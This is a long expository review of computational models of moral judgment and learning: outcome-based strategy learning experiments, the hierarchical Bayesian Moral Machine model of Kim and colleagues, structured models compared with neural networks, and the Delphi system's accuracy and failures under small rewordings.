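To find out what participants had learned, the researchers compared six models. Some learn which strategy works, so a good outcome from cost–benefit reasoning in the ferry dilemma makes that reasoning more likely in a later dilemma about animal experiments. Others learn only whether acting or doing nothing leads to better outcomes. Within each group, one model uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely a good outcome is, another keeps a running value without estimating probabilities, and a third does not learn.

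A Bayesian learner who starts by considering every probability of success equally likely would expect cost–benefit reasoning to succeed half the time. After it has succeeded three times out of three, she would expect it to succeed with probability 0.8. She would apply this estimate to dilemmas involving quite different rules, because her evidence is about cost–benefit reasoning as a strategy.

The table gives the share of participants whose choices each type of model explained best, with the range across the three experiments that included this comparison.

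| Type of model | When cost–benefit reasoning succeeded | When rules succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about strategies | 86–93% | 28–42% |
| Learning whether to act | 5–11% | 54–67% |
| No learning | 3–5% | 3–5% |

The Bayesian version was the best fit for most learners in both conditions. Maier and colleagues suggest that strategy learning was rarer when rules succeeded because there are many rules but only one cost–benefit strategy. Someone who learns that telling the truth works well has learned nothing about whether to kill. However, none of the six models represents learning about particular rules, so some people in the "whether to act" row may have been doing that instead.

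#### How far the learning transferred

Participants' general moral attitudes also changed. When cost–benefit reasoning had succeeded, they agreed more with statements that endorse harming some people to help others. The difference between conditions was about half a standard deviation in three experiments (0.56, 0.42 and 0.52).

The effect on real donations was weaker. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between a charity that promotes deliberately infecting volunteers to speed up vaccine research and one that supports conventional medical research. Participants for whom cost–benefit reasoning had succeeded gave the first charity £97.70 on average, compared with £86.73 from those for whom following rules had succeeded. In the third experiment, which was larger and included three donation decisions, the effect across all participants was not significant (p = .061).

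The effects on donations were clearer among participants who showed evidence of learning about strategies. In the fourth experiment, these effects appeared in an apparently unrelated study about two hours later on average, so it is unlikely that participants were just trying to please the experimenters. But the researchers identified these learners from choices they made after they were assigned to conditions. Someone who already favoured rules would look more like a strategy learner in the condition where rules succeeded, and would also donate accordingly. The difference among strategy learners could therefore partly reflect their initial views. The comparisons of all participants do not have this problem, and they support a change in attitudes more firmly than a change in donations.

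Even so, this is a broader test of transfer than predicting another division of points or another trade of money for shocks. The dilemmas had different rules and settings, and the questionnaire and donations differed from the dilemmas in format. The experiments do not test a hierarchy of groups and people, because each participant learned only from the outcomes of their own decisions.

#### Two kinds of evidence

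Maier and colleagues distinguish their mechanism from social learning because it requires no imitation, instruction, praise or blame. The two can be competing explanations for why a particular adult follows rules. She may have absorbed her parents' values, or she may have found that the exceptions she made kept turning out badly.

As general accounts of moral learning, inference from other people's choices and learning from outcomes complement each other. A learner can use the first to estimate what other people value, and the second to find out which way of deciding tends to produce results she already considers good. In the ferry case, a participant has to regard saving many passengers as a good outcome, even though one person dies, before she can learn anything about strategy from it. The experiment does not explain where that evaluation comes from.

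Learning from outcomes also makes other people's values harder to infer. If the girl's aunt stops telling white lies after one goes badly wrong, she may care about her friends' feelings as much as before. A learner who explains every change in behaviour by a change in weights would wrongly conclude that the aunt has become less kind.

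## The Moral Machine test of the hierarchical model

None of the experiments described so far tested the whole hierarchy, in which a learner estimates a group's norm and its members' weights from the same choices. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim et al., 2018) tested it with real moral judgments from the Moral Machine website. Kleiman-Weiner and Tenenbaum worked on both this paper and the 2017 model.

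### Thirteen dilemmas about a car

The Moral Machine went online in June 2016. It shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and visitors click on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five members, chosen from 20 characters that include a baby, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a criminal, a homeless person and a dog. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The total later passed 100 million, according to the project leader's page *Moral Machine (2018-2020)* on Rahwan.me.

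A session has 13 dilemmas. One is completely random, and the other 12 include two for each of six contrasts: men and women, young and old, fit and unfit, high and low status, humans and pets, and more and fewer lives. The website also varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

Visitors most strongly favoured humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than for old ones, so visitors spared the young about three times out of four. A model using only this average would predict about three quarters of those choices correctly.

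Preferences also differ between countries. Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries and found three clusters, which they call Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. Demographic differences were small. Among the 492,921 visitors who completed a survey, no split by age, gender, education, income, politics or religion reversed any of the average preferences. But averages can hide individual differences, since a person who always saves the old cancels out one who always saves the young. Kim and colleagues wanted to estimate each person's weights.

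### From characters to weights

The model starts with a list of 24 numbers for each outcome, which count the survivors of each type and record a few other facts, such as how many of them were crossing on a red light. A fixed table of ones and zeros converts this list into 18 abstract features. An old woman, for example, counts as old, as female and as human. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, list the features:

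- Fourteen describe the characters: male, female, young, old, infant, pregnant, large, fit, executive, doctor, homeless, criminal, human and non-human.
- Three describe their situation: passenger, crossing legally and crossing illegally.
- One records whether the car swerves.

The utility of an outcome is a weighted sum of its features:

u = Σ_d w_d × λ_d

Here λ_d is the amount of feature d among the survivors and w_d is the respondent's weight on it. The model calculates the probability of swerving from the difference in utility between the two outcomes, using the same formula as the 2017 model but without β.

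In one of the website's own examples, a car that stays on course kills two old men and an old woman who are crossing on red. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it. The weights below are made up.

| Feature | Amount if it swerves | Amount if it stays | Weight | Effect on swerving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Male | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Female | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
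| Old | 3 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Young | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Passenger | 0 | 3 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Crossing illegally | 3 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Car swerves | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The effects add up to −2.5, so this respondent would choose to swerve with probability 0.08. If the pedestrians had a green light, and she gave crossing legally a weight of 0.2, the total would be −1.0 and the probability 0.27. Her answer to the original dilemma is evidence about five weights, so the learner needs other dilemmas to infer whether she cares more about age or about jaywalking.

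This model keeps none of the 2017 model's six principles, although the researchers present it as an extension. The respondent is not in the scene, and Awad and colleagues did not vary whether the characters were her relatives or friends. The model does keep the earlier mathematical form, with its weighted sum, noisy choices and group norm. Unlike in the 2017 model, the weights can be negative, so a criminal can count for less than other people.

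The model has no β and its weights need not add up to one, so larger weights could mean either that a person cares more or that they choose more consistently.

### A group norm with learned correlations

As in the 2017 model, each respondent's weights come from a normal distribution around a group norm. The 2017 simulations fixed the spread of that distribution, Σ, whereas Kim and colleagues infer it and also allow correlations between weights. They expect a culture that values infants highly to value pregnant women highly too, so a learner can use one weight to estimate the other. Suppose the two weights have a correlation of 0.8 and each has a variance of 1 within the group. If the learner finds out that someone's weight on infants is 1 above the norm, her best guess for that person's weight on pregnancy rises by 0.8 and the variance of that guess falls from 1 to 0.36, even if she hasn't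 seen the person judge a dilemma with a pregnant woman in it.

Kim and colleagues fitted the model to 1,287 judgments from 99 randomly chosen Danish respondents. The model had to estimate 1,782 individual weights, 18 group averages, and 171 variances and covariances, which is more unknowns than judgments. This is possible only because the group distribution ties the individual weights together. The researchers show the Danish norm, the correlations and the quite different weights of three respondents. Nobody knows these people's true weights, so the example illustrates the model's output but not whether it is right.

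The paper does not discuss an odd consequence of its prior on the group norm, which is a normal distribution centred on zero with the same Σ as the members. This prior has the same effect as adding an imaginary group member who is indifferent to everything. Suppose four people have weights on human life that average 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With the imaginary member included, and no other prior on the spread, the best-fitting norm is 2.4 and the standard deviation is about 1.3. The model therefore greatly overestimates the small disagreement among them, and pools too little on the question where the norm is most informative. With 128 people the standard deviation is 0.56, so the distortion matters mainly in small samples.

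### Predicting held-out judgments

For the main test, Kim and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 respondents who had completed at least one session, and kept the first 13 judgments of each. This cutoff was sensible because after 13 dilemmas the website shows people how their preferences compare with everyone else's. From this pool they drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people. Each model learned from each person's first eight judgments and predicted the other five.

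They compared the full model with three simpler ones.

| Model | Whose weights | What the weights apply to | Group level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character model | One set for everybody | The 24 original entries | No |
| Shared-feature model | One set for everybody | The 18 features | No |
| Separate-person model | One set for each person | The 18 features | No |
| Hierarchical model | One set for each person | The 18 features | Yes, with correlations |

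The hierarchical model's accuracy rose steadily as the sample grew, and the two models with shared weights also improved. The separate-person model could not improve, because each person's judgments affect only that person's weights. The paper plots the accuracies but does not give the exact values. Kim and colleagues interpret the gaps between the curves as the gains from abstraction, from individual weights and from the group level.

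#### Abstraction

The gap between the character model and the shared-feature model measures what abstraction adds. The character model can express every preference that the shared-feature model can, because it can give the old woman the sum of the shared-feature model's weights for "old", "female" and "human". The shared-feature model learns faster, because a judgment about an old man also changes its estimate for old women. With enough data the character model would predict just as well, and it would predict better if people valued women doctors more than the separate weights for women and for doctors imply. A gain from abstraction in samples of 4 to 128 people therefore supports the claim that structure helps when data are sparse, but it doesn't establish that these 18 features describe how people think about the dilemmas.

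#### Individual differences

The shared-feature model predicts the same answer for everyone, while the hierarchical model gives each person their own weights and learns how those weights are correlated. The gap between the two models therefore reflects the combined benefit of individual weights and learned correlations. The researchers did not test a model with a group norm and independent weights, so no comparison isolates the effect of the correlations.

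#### The group level

The gap between the separate-person model and the hierarchical model is the closest thing to a test of pooling. Eight choices between two options carry at most eight bits of information about 18 weights, so a model that fits each person separately has to leave most of the weights close to their prior. If the dilemmas come in random order, there is about a one in eight chance that both of a person's dilemmas on age fall among the last five. The separate-person model then has little information for predicting those choices, while the hierarchical model can use what it has inferred about the group.

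But the separate-person model is not a strong baseline. If its prior is centred on zero, like the prior for the group norm, it initially treats a preference for saving a dog over a child as just as likely as the reverse. Part of the gain from the group level may come from learning what every adult already knows. A stronger baseline would start from the known worldwide averages and then learn about each person separately.

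#### What the models had to predict

Each person in the test had also supplied eight judgments for training, so the test measures how well the models generalise to new cases of a familiar kind. The hierarchical model can also use the norm to predict the choices of someone it has no data on. The researchers had thousands of unused respondents to test this on, but reported no such test.

Kim and colleagues also drew people from the whole pool and assumed that they belonged to one group, so the group's norm was the average of the sample rather than the norm of an actual community. The model did not use respondents' nationalities. The results therefore bear on the statistical benefits of pooling, but not on whether people in the same culture share a moral norm that helps to predict their judgments.

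A single sample of the smallest size gives only a rough estimate of a model's accuracy, because four people supply only 20 test judgments. If the true accuracy were 75%, the estimate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, compared with about 2 for a sample of 128 people.

### Response times

If the model describes how people decide, they should take longer over choices for which its probability of swerving is close to 0.5. Kim and colleagues defined certainty as the distance between that probability and 0.5. In the worked example, the respondent's certainty is 0.42 when the pedestrians cross on red and 0.23 when they cross on green, so she should answer faster in the first case. The test used 22,451 judgments by 1,727 respondents in the United States and left out any that took more than two minutes. On average, people did respond faster when certainty was higher.

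This is weaker evidence than the prediction test. The researchers inferred each person's weights first and then calculated the certainty of that person's judgments, apparently including those they had used to infer the weights. They also did not compare the hierarchical model's predictions of response times with those of the simpler models, which might have done just as well because some dilemmas are easy for almost everybody. Response times also include reading time, and a choice between one man and one dog is both easy to make and quicker to take in than a choice between two groups of five. Kim's master's thesis, *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles*, treats response times as a third aid to rapid learning, alongside abstraction and the relation between individual and society.

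### Limits of the test

Kim and colleagues motivate their approach by contrasting it with deep learning, which they say often needs millions of labelled examples. But all four models they test use a weighted sum, so the experiment compares structured learners with each other, not with a neural network or any other flexible model that learns its own features. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) and *ConjointNet* (2025) have since fitted flexible models to the same dataset.

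The researchers chose the features by hand, and the website's designers had chosen the characters to bring out much the same contrasts. A dilemma about age usually sets young characters against old ones, so a feature for age is almost bound to help. Kim and colleagues suggest that future models could also infer the features, using statistical methods that do not fix the number of features in advance. They also say it would be interesting to learn weights in one kind of dilemma and apply them in another. Without such a test, their results do not show whether someone who learned from dilemmas about car crashes could predict judgments about, say, organ transplants.

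The data also have weaknesses. Visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn that they may not represent their countries. The dilemmas present every death as certain and every character's age and occupation as known, but a real driver could not be sure of these things. The choices had no real consequences, and few people have ever had to choose whom to run over, so the weights may not predict how people would act.

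The estimated weights can also be objectionable. Awad and colleagues found a weak but clear preference for sparing executives over homeless people and athletes over overweight people. They contrast the strong preference for sparing the young with a German ethics commission's rule against any distinction based on personal features such as age. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects to Kim's approach because preferences are facts about people and may express prejudice as easily as a sense of justice. Kim and colleagues do not say how a car should combine everybody's weights, but they refer to *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which combines the estimated preferences of 1.3 million Moral Machine respondents by voting.

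### A driving simulator and some other dilemmas

Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, doubted that visitors to a game-like website take it seriously, and refitted the model to laboratory data from a German virtual-reality study. In that study, 201 people completed a series of drives in which they had to steer into one of two lanes. The obstacles included men, old men, boys and kneeling men, and sometimes the driver's life was at stake. Each person faced 24 test scenarios.

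With six features, the hierarchical model predicted 82% of held-out choices. It did better than a model with one set of weights for everybody and a model that weighted every feature equally. The equal-weight model is a very weak baseline, but the comparison with shared weights is evidence that individual weights are useful in a setting slightly closer to real driving.

Sivill mainly found that the model's accuracy depends on the priors. Accuracy improved when the prior allowed stronger correlations between weights, and again when the prior allowed people to differ more from the group norm. A version with heavy-tailed distributions did best on one split of the data but was less consistent across splits. All these changes weaken the pull towards the average, which suggests that the original settings pooled too much, at least for these drivers.

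Sivill also asked participants to rate statements of principle, such as "Protecting oneself should have priority over protecting others". Centring each person's prior halfway between the group norm and that person's ratings raised accuracy to 85.5%, though the result varied a lot between splits of the data. This resembles the 2017 proposal to treat a remark like "Family comes first!" as evidence about weights. Participants gave their ratings after the drives, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

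Finally, Sivill applied the method to a more varied set of 20 dilemmas, about subjects from coma patients to bear attacks, that another team had given to 224 people. These dilemmas required new features, and it was not obvious which to use. Accuracy rose as Sivill added features, up to seven, and then fell. With eleven features, the algorithm did not converge. Sivill calls this a transfer to a new domain, but only the method was transferred. The model learned new weights from these dilemmas, so the experiment did not test whether weights learned in one kind of situation predict choices in another.

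### When weights do not follow a normal distribution

Wiedeman and colleagues tested the normality assumption with simulated respondents, whose average weights they based roughly on the Danish estimates. They created populations of 3,000 people, one with normally distributed weights and five with increasingly skewed ones, and gave each person 13 dilemmas. The hierarchical learner received the exact group averages and covariances, so it only had to infer each individual's weights.

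The hierarchical model predicted better than a learner that considered each person separately, in every population. A prior of roughly the right shape therefore helped even when the true weights were far from normally distributed, although a neural network did better still in the skewed populations. This test is a best case for pooling, because a real learner would also have to estimate the norm, and the simulated people chose by the same formula that the learner used to interpret them.

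### Recent analyses of dilemma choices

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) follows Kim and colleagues in describing Moral Machine choices with 24 weights, but it drops the hierarchy and fits the weights separately for each of 137 countries. It leaves out countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios. A hierarchical model could have included these countries by pooling their data with those of others, perhaps within the three clusters that Awad and colleagues found. The paper also treats each country as a single voter, which removes the disagreement within countries that the 2018 model was built to represent.

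Another way to avoid pooling is to study only people who have answered many questions. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) restricts the Moral Machine data to respondents with between 100 and 500 judgments and screens out bots. With that much data per person, the group norm adds much less. But people who make at least 100 judgments, which takes nearly eight sessions, are probably even less typical than the average visitor.

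Psychologists more often use *mixed-effects* models, which apply the same idea on a smaller scale. In the simplest version, each person or dilemma has a baseline, called a random intercept, drawn from a common normal distribution. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses random intercepts for both participants and scenarios in a survey of 132 people, who judged whether to break rules such as "Do not kill". A participant with a high intercept is more willing to break a rule in any scenario. This model pools one number per person instead of the 18 in Kim's model, so it needs less data, but an intercept alone can't describe someone who is strict about killing and relaxed about the law. *Null hypothesis significance testing vs. Bayesian inference using generalized linear mixed models* fits a mixed-effects model to choices in three dilemmas, once with Bayesian methods and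 once with conventional ones.

Pooling over dilemmas can keep a model from overfitting to each one. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) compares several models on a score where values closer to zero are better. A model with a random intercept for each dilemma scored −0.315. Models that estimated each dilemma's effect separately, without pooling, scored −0.333 or −0.396, depending on how they were fitted. But a model that ignored which dilemma people were judging also scored −0.315, so pooling here was better than estimating separate effects but no better than leaving the dilemma out. Adding respondents' nationality improved the scores by no more than 0.0006, so nationality seems to be a poor choice of group for predicting everyday judgments, whatever its value in the Moral Machine.

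Differences between countries are also hard to interpret when the model doesn't separately measure how consistently people choose. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) asked people in several countries to choose between AI systems that followed different ethical principles. A single set of weights for all countries fitted significantly worse than separate sets, but the test could not show whether people in different countries had different priorities or whether some just chose more consistently than others. The researchers therefore considered a *mixed logit*, economists' version of a hierarchical choice model, which can represent both kinds of variation. Applied to the Moral Machine, such a model might show that some of the differences in Kim's weights come from how carefully people answered.

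## Structured models against end-to-end learning of verdicts

Kim and colleagues compared structured models only with each other, so their comparison doesn't show whether a structured model also beats a flexible one that learns directly from verdicts. Supporters of structure argue that a model with built-in principles should predict moral judgments better when there are few examples, because it has less to learn. They also argue that it should do better in new kinds of situation, because principles, unlike memorised patterns, carry over to them.

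### What structure saves and what it costs

Suppose a hospital repeatedly asks a volunteer which of two patients should get a kidney. She cares whether a patient has children to look after, but only if the patient is young. She picks a parent over a non-parent with probability 0.88 when both patients are young and 0.5 when both are old.

A weighted sum has one weight for dependants, so it must predict the same probability for both kinds of pair. A more flexible model estimates the two probabilities separately. If the volunteer answers n questions of each kind, the expected squared error of the estimates, averaged over the two kinds, is

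- 0.089/n + 0.036 with a single weight
- 0.177/n with two separate estimates

The single weight halves the random error because it is estimated from all her answers. But the best single probability is 0.69, which is 0.19 away from each true value, and the resulting squared error of 0.036 remains however many questions she answers.

| Answers of each kind | Error with a single weight | Error with separate estimates |
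|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.177 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.089 |
| 5 | 0.054 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 0.041 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.037 | 0.002 |

The single weight is more accurate with one or two answers of each kind and less accurate with three or more. If the volunteer cared about dependants equally at every age, the single weight would have half the error of the separate estimates at every sample size. A structured model therefore needs less data when its assumptions are right, but wrong assumptions limit its accuracy. With many features and possible interactions, a flexible model has far more to estimate, so it usually needs much more data to become more accurate than a structured one.

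A modeller can also compromise by giving the interaction between age and dependants its own parameter, with a prior centred on zero. The model then behaves like a weighted sum until the answers provide evidence of an interaction. But the modeller has to think of the interaction first or include many candidate interactions.

Keswani and colleagues' simulations showed that departures from fixed weights can remove much of the benefit of choosing questions carefully, but how often people's decisions depart from them is an empirical question. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) approaches the problem through a qualitative study of kidney-allocation decisions. Asking people how they decide can reveal rules that a modeller would not have thought to include, although people's explanations may not match what they do.

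### What a fair test needs

Both models should learn from the same judgments, and the researchers should report accuracy at several sample sizes because, as the volunteer's case shows, a comparison at a single size can favour either model.

The models also need the same description of each case. If the structured model receives facts that someone has already coded, such as "young, two dependants", while another system has to extract them from a paragraph of text, that system's errors may come from misreading the text rather than from poor moral generalisation.

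The flexible model should be a strong one. A network designed for millions of examples will perform worse than necessary on a few hundred, but modellers can adapt it to scarce data by making it smaller or penalising large weights.

The researchers also have to decide what to hold out. If they split individual judgments at random, the same dilemma can appear in both the training and test data, and a flexible model can do well by memorising it. Holding out whole dilemmas prevents this, but it only tests new cases of a familiar kind. To test the other kinds of generalisation, they would have to hold out people, and then whole kinds of situation, for example by training on car crashes and testing on organ transplants.

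Finally, a model's accuracy should be compared with the highest accuracy achievable. If 70% of people swerve in some dilemma, a model with no information about who is answering can predict at most 70% of their answers correctly.

### Weighted choices against a neural network

The most informative comparison of this kind is *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019). It uses about 12.5 million judgments from the Moral Machine data in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Agrawal and colleagues fitted four structured models and a neural network to 80% of the data and tested them on the rest.

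The structured models are weighted sums over the characters on each side, with the same noisy choice rule as Kim's model. The simplest one weights every character equally. The next has one weight for humans and another for animals. A third, called "Utilitarian", has a separate weight for each of the 20 character types. The "Expanded" model adds two penalties, one for a side that the car can spare only by swerving and one for a side crossing illegally.

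The network receives 42 numbers: 20 for the characters on each side, one for the car's position and one for the crossing signal. This is the same information that the Expanded model receives. But the Expanded model assumes that a girl has the same value on either side and that the characters' values add up, while the network has to learn any such regularities from the data.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
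| All characters equal | 57.1% |
| Humans and animals weighted differently | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | 73.2% |
| Expanded | 76.3% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

With millions of judgments, the network beat the best of these structured models by about one percentage point, but it overtook them only at around 100,000 judgments. The structured models already performed very well with the amount of data a large laboratory experiment would collect. This is good evidence that, for car dilemmas, structure reduces the amount of data a model needs.

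The comparison probably overstates the advantage of structure on small datasets. Agrawal and colleagues used the same network throughout, with three layers of 32 units and over 3,000 parameters, while the Expanded model has 22. They also trained the network without dropout, a common way to keep a network from memorising its data. A smaller or more constrained network might have overtaken the structured model with less data.

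The follow-up, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, repeated the comparison on 15.2 million judgments and held out whole dilemmas, so the network could not succeed by memorizing them. The structured model, now called "Hybrid", scored 75.6% and the network scored 76.8%. Predicting the majority choice in each dilemma scores 80.4%, which is a slightly generous ceiling because the majorities are computed from the same judgments being predicted. Even so, the Hybrid model covers 84% of the distance from guessing to this ceiling, and the network covers 88%.

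Neither model is given information about who is answering, so both miss most disagreement between people. A model that also estimates each person's weights, as Kim's does, could in principle exceed 80.4%. The choice between a weighted sum and a network may therefore matter less in practice than whether the model represents individuals. In Wiedeman and colleagues' simulations, the network had the advantage only when people's weights were skewed, which also suggests that the best choice depends on how people vary.

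### Using the network to find missing principles

Agrawal and colleagues mainly wanted to know why the network did better than the structured model. If a flexible model predicts something that a structured model misses, the structured model probably lacks a principle. They used the network to look for such principles and then added them to the structured model.

Looking instead for the dilemmas in which the structured model disagrees most with the data mostly turns up noise when the dataset is very large. In one dilemma, the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Of the 649 respondents, 99.4% chose to kill the humans, compared with 11% to 26% in 44 similar dilemmas. Chance could hardly produce such a difference with 649 independent respondents, so the data for this dilemma are probably faulty. The network, which had learned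 from the similar dilemmas, predicted 17%.

Suppose f is the true share of people who choose an option, g is the structured model's prediction, and the data are y = f + noise, where the noise has variance σ². The average squared gap between the data and the structured model is

E(y − g)² = E(f − g)² + σ²

The first term is the error that the researchers want to find, and the second hides it. If they replace the data with the network's prediction f̂, the gap becomes

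E(f̂ − g)² = E(f − g)² + 2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E(f̂ − f)²

The last two terms come from the network's errors. They shrink as the network learns from more data, while σ² does not. Once their sum is smaller than σ², the network's predictions indicate the structured model's errors better than the data do. Nobody can check this condition directly, because f is unknown, so the researchers assumed it held once the network predicted better than the structured model.

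#### A principle about humans and animals

Many of the largest gaps involved one human crossing illegally and one pet crossing legally, with the car heading for the human. The structured model penalises the human once for breaking the law and again because the car must swerve to save them. Together these penalties outweigh the difference in value between the human and the pet, so the model predicts that most people will save the pet, when in fact most save the human.

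The missing principle is that humans take priority when the choice is between humans and animals, and the researchers' five examples can be used to calculate how much weight it needs. A probability p corresponds to a difference in value of log(p / (1 − p)). For the man and the cat, the structured model's probability of 0.31 corresponds to −0.81, and the observed 0.69 corresponds to +0.81, so the model needs an extra 1.62 in favour of the human. The same calculation gives 1.62 for the pregnant woman, 1.86 for the baby, 1.61 for the doctor and 1.53 for the old woman. These values are similar enough that adding a single term of 1.65, their average, corrects all five predictions.

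| Human against pet | People who saved the human | Structured model | With an extra 1.65 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant woman, cat | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Baby in a stroller, cat | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Male doctor, dog | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Man, cat | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Old woman, cat | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The researchers refitted all the weights after adding the principle, so its final weight is different. But the example shows why adjusting the original weights would not have been enough. Raising the value of every human would also change the model's predictions for groups that mix humans and pets. Reducing the penalty for jaywalking would worsen its predictions for choices between two humans, where people care about the signal. The new principle depends on what is on both sides of the road, which a sum over one side's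 characters cannot represent.

Once the structured model included this principle, it overestimated how often people would save a criminal instead of an animal, so *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* added a separate term for that case. A preregistered experiment confirmed the effect. Participants saved a criminal over a dog 63–78% of the time, but saved a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man over a dog 79–91% of the time.

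#### How much the new principles helped

The contrast between humans and animals was one of six that the Moral Machine's designers built into the website. In their first paper, Agrawal and colleagues added all six to the structured model, which raised its accuracy from 76.3% to 77.1%, close to the network's 77.4%.

They also gave the six contrasts to the network as extra inputs, which made it more accurate with small datasets but no better with large ones. The original network had apparently learned the contrasts on its own, but needed a lot of data. This may be the clearest evidence in the study that built-in principles can substitute for data, because the two networks differed only in whether they received the principles.

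An automatic search was less successful. The follow-up paper tried a Bayesian method that started with 1,562 features, including every combination of two or three of the original ones, and discarded those that did not clearly matter. The remaining 181 features gave 75.8% accuracy, slightly below the 76.0% that the structured model reached with six well-chosen additions. The contrasts involve too many characters at once for combinations of three to express.

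Recognising the contrasts still took human judgment, and these researchers knew how the website worked. On a dataset without designed contrasts, someone would have to find the principles with less help. The structured model also became more complex as it improved. By the time it matched the network at 76.8%, it had more than 200 weights, many for cases such as a car heading for old people who are crossing legally. Each weight still has a plain description, but it no longer makes sense to interpret one on its own. For example, a dog has a weight of 0.33 and an old man only 0.27, but other terms give the old man priority over the dog. A model with so many weights would also lose some of the structured approach's advantage on small samples.

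#### A finding that may have reversed

The follow-up also found in the Moral Machine data that when a car was heading for a boy who was crossing illegally, people saved him over an old man 64% of the time, but only 52% of the time when each of them had a man with him. A weighted sum treats these two choices the same, because the extra men cancel out. The researchers suggest that people excuse a child for breaking the law but not an adult.

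They report that a preregistered experiment supported this, with three of four predicted differences significant. But in the printed results, all four differences are in the opposite direction. In the case just described, participants saved the boy 64% of the time when he was alone and 71% of the time when a man was with him. Either the two column headings were swapped or the experiment contradicted the original finding. The test detects a difference in either direction, so a significant result does not show which explanation is correct. The result for criminals does not have this problem.

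### Delphi

The Moral Machine network learns from verdicts but still receives a structured list of characters. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presents Delphi, which instead learns from verdicts on situations described in ordinary English. It replies that "helping a friend" is good but that "helping a friend spread fake news" is bad.

The researchers started with an 11-billion-parameter language model that others had trained on general text and commonsense questions. They trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments by paid online workers. The number of independent judgments is much smaller, because the researchers turned each rule of thumb in the largest source into several statements and questions. That source contains 292,000 rules about 104,000 situations, many of them from internet forums and an advice column.

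#### What the scores mean

Delphi's published accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model of the time, when it was given no examples of the task. The two figures were measured differently. Delphi's is the average share of its written answers that human raters accepted, over two kinds of question, while GPT-3's comes from an automatic check of which label it assigned the highest probability. When GPT-3 was given 30 examples, raters accepted 82.8% of its answers. Thirty examples can hardly teach a model much about morality, so its lower score without them must have been partly due to the unfamiliar format.

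Delphi's accuracy also depended on the kind of question. It was highest, at 98.0%, when Delphi had to accept or reject general statements such as "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend". It was 80.4% when Delphi had to classify an action as good, bad or a matter of discretion.

These comparisons are now mainly of historical interest. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples, but GPT-4 dates from 2023 and later models have overtaken it. General-purpose chatbots, which people already use as decision aids, have largely taken over the role of specialised systems like Delphi. Delphi's performance in learning verdicts from many examples does not show how well these newer models learn principles from a few.

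#### How much data Delphi needed

A Delphi model trained on 0.1% of the training examples, or roughly 1,400 judgments, reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 93.2% when trained on the full dataset. So learning verdicts end to end does not always require as many examples as the Moral Machine network, which needed about 100,000.

The difference is probably that Delphi had already learned what friends, promises and fake news are from large amounts of text, while the Moral Machine network was trained from scratch. That earlier training serves partly as a prior. It weakens the usual argument for built-in principles, because a designer can also supply background knowledge by training a model on text. A fair comparison would have to count that text as data or give the structured learner something equivalent.

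The kind of training example mattered as well as the number. Jiang and colleagues trained one version on simple actions, such as "speaking", and another on a mixture that also included actions in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The version trained on the mixture was more accurate (89.7% against 87.1%), even though its training set was a seventh as large. To judge actions in context, a learner seems to need examples in which context changes the verdict.

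#### Failures under small changes

Delphi judged 88.7% of 259 new situations correctly. The researchers had made these situations by adding details to simple actions. Delphi disapproved of mowing the lawn at night unless the person lived in the middle of nowhere. To make that distinction, a weighted sum would need features for noise and neighbours and a rule for combining them.

But some details that should make no difference also changed its verdict. Jiang and colleagues report that it allowed someone to practise the drums at 12:00 and 12:15 but called it rude at 12:30. It called torturing a cat in secret cruel but allowed torturing a cat "if others don't see it". It condemned genocide but accepted it "if it creates jobs". In the last case, a phrase that usually accompanies good actions apparently outweighed the action itself.

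Delphi's verdicts could also change too little when the situation changed a lot. According to the Carnegie Council, it gave the same verdict, "okay", on spending $15,000 and $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children. Delphi also had trouble with legal exceptions. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* mentions running a red light, which an emergency might excuse but being in a hurry does not.

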